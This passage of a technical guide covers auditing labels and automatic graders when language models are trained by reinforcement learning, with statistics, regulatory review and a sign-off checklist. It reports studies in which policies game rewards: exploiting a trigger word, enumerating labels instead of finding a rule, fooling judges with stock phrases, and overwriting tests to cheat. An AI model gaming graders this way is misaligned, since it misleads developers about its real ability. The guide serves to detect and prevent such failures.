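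The forward correction reweights the updates so that their average direction is right, and requires only the false-negative rate. Cai and colleagues estimate this rate during training by having a second verifier re-examine some rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the researchers had added format-dependent false negatives. With a real rule-based verifier, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

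Both methods assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. When Zhu and Kang tried the forward correction on data with 50% wrong references, it didn't reliably help, even though they supplied the true error rate. The rate doesn't identify which questions have wrong references. The backward correction also wouldn't stop a policy from learning to exploit a trigger, because a wrong answer would still get a reward of 1.29 with the trigger and −0.14 without it.

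### Adding a second verifier

A checker that uses little compute can pass its doubtful cases to a more capable one. In a system called TinyV, a small language model re-examines only the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. The survey reports a gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points, with 6% more training time per step.

The second verifier must produce few false positives, since most of the answers it receives may be wrong. Suppose the rule-based checker in the first table, which rejects 10.4% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, sends its rejections to the judge in that table. If the judge's error rates stay the same on those answers, false negatives fall to 1.7%, but false positives rise from 0 to 33.6% and J falls from 0.90 to 0.65. With the same false-negative rate, adding the judge would raise J only if the judge's false-positive rate were below about 9%. Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's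 false-positive rate is unreported.

A grader that is more accurate on a fixed set of answers may not improve training much. One trained verifier was far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker but improved the final result by only 0.8 points. In one set of experiments, training a judge on outputs it had wrongly rewarded prevented collapse, but a new search found other outputs that the improved judge sometimes wrongly rewarded.

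Occasional use of a correct verifier can help more. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using one on every tenth step turned most of a plateau into a delay, but preventing the collapse with the trigger "python" required one on every second step. Even then, the policy generally kept using the trigger, but combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier accepted everything, so the policy learned only from the correct one. Having a person check every second step is unlikely to be affordable.

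### Repairing references and tests

The training method does not correct wrong reference answers. Gupta and Joshi found that rechecking the references was the only remedy shown to work for Zhu and Kang's data. A good place to start is questions where the policy repeatedly gives the same answer and the verifier keeps rejecting it. The policy may be making a consistent mistake, but the reference may also be wrong or incomplete. If a question has several valid answers, the reference needs to list them all or the question needs to specify which one is required.

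This search misses wrong references that match the policy's own mistakes, because the verifier accepts those answers. So someone also has to check a random sample, as with labels.

For code, a team should first run the known solution against the tests, as Plesner and colleagues did. If the solution fails, either it or a test is wrong. The team should then run programs known to be incorrect, to check that the tests reject them. In an audit of a well-known set of software repair tasks, 28.5% of the sampled tasks had tests that accepted at least one incorrect program. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list, and all the tests use lists of positive numbers. A program that initializes the maximum to zero will pass, although it wrongly returns 0 for a list containing −3, −5 and −8. Adding a test with only negative numbers would catch this error.

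Generating many more tests automatically can create the opposite problem. In the same audit, 61.9% of repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected the known solution. A team should therefore rerun the known solution after every change to the tests.

Fixing an automatic grader may not require repairing every test. In one study of short Python problems, 16 sampled programs per problem were enough to predict where weak tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the expected false positives. The weak tests had raised the training reward without changing accuracy on new problems, so training scores alone would have exaggerated the model's progress.

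### Correct answers for the wrong reasons

A verifier can grade every final answer correctly and still reward something the developer doesn't want. If a policy makes two arithmetic mistakes that cancel out, it gets the same reward as if it had solved the problem properly. Gupta and Joshi point out that whether this is a false positive depends on what the reward is for. It is one if the developer wants valid reasoning, but not if only the answer matters.

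In one logic benchmark, the policy had to work out a general rule from examples, but the checker tested only whether the policy's output gave each example the right label. Some policies learned to list the labels one by one without finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The checker applied its criterion perfectly, but the criterion did not require a general rule, which was the purpose of the task. A second check that required the rule to work when the examples had different names almost eliminated the gap between the training reward and the true reward.

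Grading with a written list of criteria has the same weakness, because a better judge can't correct criteria that leave out what makes an answer good. In a study of medical answers, a strong judge applied the criteria much more reliably than a weak one, but other judges, who didn't see the criteria, preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

A policy may also carry over bad habits from earlier training. In another study, researchers trained six models on worked solutions from another model, 1.2% of which cheated by tampering with the tests. They then trained the six models by reinforcement learning in an environment where they could overwrite the tests. Two began cheating within 100 steps, and their true reward collapsed. Two of eight models trained without the worked solutions also learned to cheat, but their true reward only levelled off. Choosing the worked solutions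 by their true reward instead of by whether they passed the tests removed the inherited habit.

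## Deciding whether labels and rewards are consistent enough

A team that has written its rule, measured agreement and tested its graders still has to decide whether to train. Before it looks at any results, it should write down how much error it can accept, because people can justify almost any error rate after they have seen it.

### Setting the limits

Suppose a factory has 100,000 labelled pills, 1,000 of which are defective. Annotators marked 100 of the defective pills "OK" and made no other mistakes. The labels are 99.9% correct overall, but 10% of the defective pills are mislabelled.

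A single average error rate can't express different limits for defective and good pills. If the factory can accept wrong labels on only 1% of defective pills, that allows ten mistakes among about 99,000 "OK" labels, or 0.01%. It may be able to accept wrong labels on 2% of the good pills, or 1,980 mistakes, because those mistakes only waste some stock.

The limits should follow from what the trained system has to do. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must locate stop signs to within 1.2 metres. If the labels misplace some signs by a metre, the detector has only 20 centimetres left for its own errors.

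Each group of cases that could have its own problem also needs its own limit. The group might be a class, a site, a camera, a language or one annotator's work. In the earlier cyclist example, 10% of all labels were wrong, including every label on a daytime cyclist.

### How many items to check

In an audit, someone relabels a random sample without seeing the existing labels, and an item is clean if the two labels match. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independently sampled items are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if all n items are clean, the team can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n, which is 1% for 300 items.

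This is a strict test. If the true rate is 0.5%, which is well within the limit, a sample of 300 will still contain at least one error 78% of the time. A larger sample can allow a few errors and still support the same limit:

| Errors allowed | Items needed to support a 1% limit | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 22% |
| 1 | 475 | 31% |
| 2 | 630 | 39% |
| 5 | 1,050 | 57% |
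| 10 | 1,700 | 76% |

The team has to choose a row in advance. If it finds an error in 300 items and then keeps adding items until some row fits, it can no longer claim 95% confidence. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) recommends this kind of pass-or-fail test, known as acceptance sampling. It reports that the test can need up to 50% fewer items than estimating the error rate, with the same statistical guarantees.

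After correcting a problem, the team needs to check a new sample. Zhu and Kang did this when they used a language model to remove correct answers from a set of supposedly wrong ones. They read 100 of its decisions, added the mistakes they found to its instructions, and read another 100. The last sample had no errors, so they estimated the error rate at no more than 3%.

Few published datasets come with this much evidence. According to *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), only 18% of the publications with human annotation reported an error rate. The median rate was 6% and the median sample was 200 items. A 6% rate measured on 200 items has a margin of error of more than three percentage points.

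The 3/n rule also assumes that the auditor notices every error. Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, had a language model review pairs of English questions and database queries before experts checked them. When the model reported an error, it was right 90.6% of the time, but it found only 24.5% of the errors. If a reviewer like that found no errors in 300 items, the limit would be 3/(300 × 0.245), or about 4%. Newer models may do better, and people miss errors too. A team can estimate the share of errors a reviewer misses by hiding known errors in the sample.

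Finally, the items have to be independent. Three hundred frames from ten videos give much less information than 300 separate photographs, because an annotator who misjudges one frame will probably misjudge the next. The same is true of verdicts on several answers to one question. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question, though the question's difficulty may explain part of it. With that correlation, the usual formula gives 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53), so eight verdicts provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. It is better to check one answer to each of 300 questions than several answers to each of fewer questions.

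### Why a rare class needs its own sample

If a class makes up 1% of the data, a random sample of 300 items will contain about three examples of it, with a 5% chance of containing none. Even if those three have no errors, the error rate for the class could be as high as 63%. To support a 1% limit on that error rate, the team needs 300 examples of the class, or all of them if there are fewer.

Checking many groups makes a false pass more likely. If ten groups each have an error rate right at the limit, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them passes. Checking 530 items in each group instead of 300 brings that chance back to about 5%.

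Checking only items with one label misses mistakes among items with another. If the auditors check 300 of the factory's pills labelled "defect", they will find no mistakes, because the 100 defective pills labelled "OK" aren't in that group. A sample of 300 "OK" pills has a 74% chance of missing all 100, and showing that the error rate is no higher than 0.01% would take a sample of 30,000 items with no mistakes.

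Checking labels where mistakes are likely takes less work. Suppose a simple program finds 2,000 "OK" pills with a dark line in the photograph, and nearly all of the 100 mislabelled pills are among them. The error rate in that group is about 5%, so a sample of 300 is almost certain to reveal the problem. The team should still check a random sample of the other pills, in case the program misses some kinds of scratch.

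### Training on original and corrected labels

An audit measures how many labels are wrong, but people may still disagree about whether the errors matter. The most direct way to find out is a small experiment:

1. Draw a random sample of several hundred training items.
2. Correct the labels, and have a second person verify each correction. If an item has no right answer, drop it from both versions.
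3. Train the same model on the original version and on the corrected version, with the same settings, and repeat each run a few times.
4. Test both on data that someone else has checked.
5. Compare the scores overall and for each group that has its own limit.

Zhu and Kang's experiment with original and corrected database questions followed this design. They tested the models on an existing set of 498 questions, 161 of which another group had corrected, and two of the researchers inspected those corrections. Without this step, models could have scored higher by repeating the annotators' mistakes. On a test of this size, chance could produce a gap of five or six points between two models, so the smallest gap among their five models, 5.7%, would have been weak evidence by itself. All five gaps favored the corrected data, which is more convincing.

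Zhu and Choi then corrected about 2,500 questions from the same training set. A model trained on these scored 11% and 16% higher on two checked versions of the test than one trained on the original set. Their work also shows how a systematic error in the data can carry over to a trained model. One question asked how many male users had posted a tweet with over 1,000 likes, but the reference query counted tweets, so it counted some users more than once. A model trained on uncorrected data removed duplicates properly in only 5 of the 30 test problems that required it.

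A small gap in the pilot supports training on the labels as they are, if the test was large enough to detect a gap that would matter. It also helps to run the pilot at two sizes, such as 300 and 600 items. If the gap shrinks as the sample grows, the errors are probably close to random, and more data may make up for them. If the gap stays the same or grows, the model is probably learning the errors.

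### Relabelling or collecting more

If labels flip randomly between two classes at a rate e, a project needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as much data, by the earlier formula. At a rate of 10%, that is 56% more examples, so correcting existing labels is cheaper if checking each one costs less than 56% of the price of adding a new example. If a new pill costs $1 to photograph and label, and checking an old one costs 30 cents, relabeling is cheaper. At an error rate of 5%, the team would need only 23% more examples, and collecting them would be cheaper.

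This calculation assumes that relabelling removes all the errors, which takes more than one pass. In Zhu and Choi's project, 16.2% of the first corrections failed a second expert's check, and some items took four rounds. The budget should therefore include the second check.

More examples from the same process can't help with these errors:

- a mistake that all the annotators share
- a rule that changes with something visible, such as the lighting
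- a reference answer that is wrong every time its question comes up
- a cut-off that is wrong on average
- a label that depends on information missing from the training data

The first four need a better rule or corrected labels, and the last needs the missing information. Sometimes the fix requires no new examples. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of eye scans in which three specialists labelled by majority vote, then discussed their disagreements. The same model made 30% fewer errors with the labels from the discussion than with the majority-vote labels.

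Relabelling can't add cases that the dataset lacks. If no pill in the dataset has a scratch under the coating, the team has to find pills that do.

### Watching rewards during training

A grader that passes an audit before reinforcement learning can still fail later, because the policy's answers change. Zhu and Choi's grader accepted a database query if it returned the same result as the reference query on an example database. In one case, the policy's query averaged the prices of a customer's items when it should have averaged the totals of the customer's orders. The query passed because each of that customer's orders in the example database contained only one item.

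The researchers compared the grader's verdicts with those of VeriEQL, a program that searches for other small databases on which two queries give different results. Over 300 training steps, between 28.8% and 38.4% of the rewarded queries were wrong by this test, and the share didn't fall as the policy improved.

A team should therefore have a trusted grader, which may be a slower program or a person, score a sample of answers throughout training. The average of these scores estimates the true reward, and the team can compare it with the training reward for the same answers. The difference between the two is

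training reward − true reward = (share wrong × false-positive rate) − (share right × false-negative rate).

The difference alone can mislead. If half the answers are right and the false-positive and false-negative rates are both 20%, the difference is zero even though one verdict in five is wrong. The difference can also grow for the harmless reason that more answers are right. With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, it goes from −5 to −17 percentage points as the share of right answers rises from 50% to 90%. The team should therefore re-estimate both error rates at each check, using the policy's current answers.

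How often to check depends on how quickly a policy can learn to exploit a fault. In studies that Gupta and Joshi describe, the two rewards diverged at about step 250 with one logic checker and step 450 with a trained judge. When researchers deliberately biased judges, policies began to exploit most of the biases after 68 to 478 steps. Checking every 25 steps would give at least two readings before step 68, the earliest of these points.

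The team should set its stopping rule before training begins. For example, the policy could answer the same 400 held-out questions at each check, with training stopping if either of these happens twice in a row:

- The true reward is more than seven points below its best value, while the training reward has risen.
- The share of accepted answers that are wrong is above the agreed limit.

Seven points is roughly the largest difference that chance would usually produce between two samples of 400. To deal with plateaus, a third condition can stop training if the true reward hasn't improved over four checks while the training reward has risen by more than seven points. After stopping, the team should go back to the saved version with the highest true reward and read the wrong answers that the grader accepted. If those answers have something in common, it may be a trigger that the team can fix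 before resuming training.

The trusted grader can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that were trained against one language-model judge and produced answers that a stronger judge, meant to measure the true reward, also scored too high. A person should therefore read some of the highest-scoring answers at every check.

### What to report

Gupta and Joshi end their survey with a list of what studies of automatic graders should report. The same items are worth asking for when judging someone else's training run.

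| Theme | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Its name, version and settings, how it extracts answers and which ones it can handle, how finely it judges, any limit on output length, and the grader used for the final test | Answer extraction alone can shift scores on a maths test by up to 10 points |
| Verifier errors | Both error rates, or J with an interval, on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training; the pattern of errors, with false positives and false negatives tested separately; attempts to fool model-based graders; the share of invalid responses | Single symbols and stock opening phrases made one judge accept 80.6% of wrong answers on average |
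| Training | True reward beside training reward, the final and best versions, success in one attempt and in several, and variation between runs | Zhu and Kang's model trained on wrong references solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both had several attempts |
| Evaluation | More than one model family, runs with random and format-only rewards, tests newer than the model, a check for leaked test questions, and results by problem and category | In one study, models lost 21.6% of problems and gained 0.7%, while their average score stayed flat or rose |
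| Rewards without reference labels | How often the reward is right, and not only how often the model's own label is right | The two can differ widely |
| Data and release | Checked reference labels, worked solutions chosen by true reward, and published verdicts and code | Others can then look for errors that the team missed |

The list also includes a warning against treating entropy, a measure of how varied a policy's answers are, as a sign of healthy training. The list has no pass marks, so a team using it to approve a training run has to set its own. The survey's evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

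### What assurance documents and the law require

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use. The 2021 guidance requires developers to specify how accurate the data must be and to document how they checked it. The evidence can include at least three people agreeing on each label, or an expert checking a random subset. The guidance mentions consistent labelling only in an explanatory note, which says that teams should develop, document and follow a process for it.

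The 2025 version goes further by saying that accuracy requirements should limit how much labelling can vary. Its example is a rule that a bounding box must contain the entire stop sign, even if something hides part of it. As evidence, it offers staff training and random checks of the boxes. This would be hard to use for a sign-off because it gives no sample size or pass mark, and because a box around the whole photograph would satisfy the rule. A limit on how much larger than the sign a box can be would rule out such boxes.

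The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, publishes *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC-153B). Users are expected to provide evidence that they have met each objective or justify a lighter treatment. The document mentions labelling by teams as a source of uncertainty that developers need to analyse and quantify. For example, a person walking beside a bicycle could be labelled a pedestrian or a cyclist.

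SCSC-153B is more useful than AMLAS for rewards because it separates two faults. Suppose a driving simulator fails to detect that a car has left its lane and keeps giving the reward for staying in it. The environment is giving the wrong reward, which comes under objective COM1-3. If the simulator works correctly but the reward for one kilometre of progress cancels out the penalty for a crash, the reward is poorly linked to the desired behaviour, which comes under COM2-3. Comparing the simulator with real recordings could reveal the first fault, but finding the second requires people to rank whole trips. The document also suggests evaluating the policy in a separate environment, though this won't expose a bad reward function if both environments use it.

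ISO/IEC 5259 is an international series of standards on data quality for analytics and machine learning. Part 2 covers quality measures and how to report them, and Part 3 covers requirements for managing quality. A supplier that cites the series should therefore say which part it followed, which measures it used and what the results were.

For high-risk systems, Article 10 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires suitable management of training, validation and test data, including its annotation and labelling. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The article sets no acceptable error rate and doesn't mention rewards.

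These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that EU safety law already covers. According to Cobalt's *digital omnibus on ai*, systems on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes substantially afterwards, and the law doesn't define "substantially". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which may help teams that need such data to audit subgroups.

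| Document | Consistency of labels | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Requires evidence of accuracy; recommends a process for consistency and, since 2025, limits on variation | Focuses on supervised learning |
| SCSC-153B | Expects evidence for each objective; names inconsistent labelling as one source of uncertainty | Separates wrong rewards from badly designed ones |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Covers measuring, reporting and managing data quality | Concerned with data |
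| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Requires management of labelling and data as free of errors as possible; doesn't name consistency | Not mentioned |

AMLAS comes closest to requiring evidence of consistency. But a team could follow its guidance, or comply with Article 10, without having two people label the same item, so the team has to set that requirement itself.

### Sign-off checklist

| Evidence | Pass condition | Action on failure |
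|---|---|---|
| Written error limits | One for each class and important group, dated before the audit | Agree on limits before checking any labels |
| Labelling rule, with a version number on every label | Annotators working separately disagree only within the stated tolerance | Revise the rule and relabel the cases it affects |
| Blind audit of each group | The upper 95% limit, adjusted for errors the auditor misses, is below the group's limit | Find the cause, relabel the group and draw a new sample |
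| Search for rare cases under other labels | Missed cases are within the limit for that class | Check every item in the suspect group |
| Test set | People outside the labelling team have checked it against the rule | Correct the test set before comparing any models |
| Training on original and corrected labels | The gap is too small to matter, overall and in each important group | Relabel, or collect more data if the errors are random and new examples cost less |
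| Reward tests before training | Equivalent cases get equal rewards, no loop beats finishing the task, and people rank whole episodes the same way | Redesign the reward and repeat the tests |
| Grader errors on the policy's own answers | Both error rates are within their limits at the start and at every check | Repair the grader or add a second one |
| True reward beside training reward | No stopping condition has occurred | Stop, return to the best saved version and read the accepted wrong answers |
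| Records | Someone else could repeat the audit from the stored labels, verdicts, versions and dates | Withhold approval until the records are complete |
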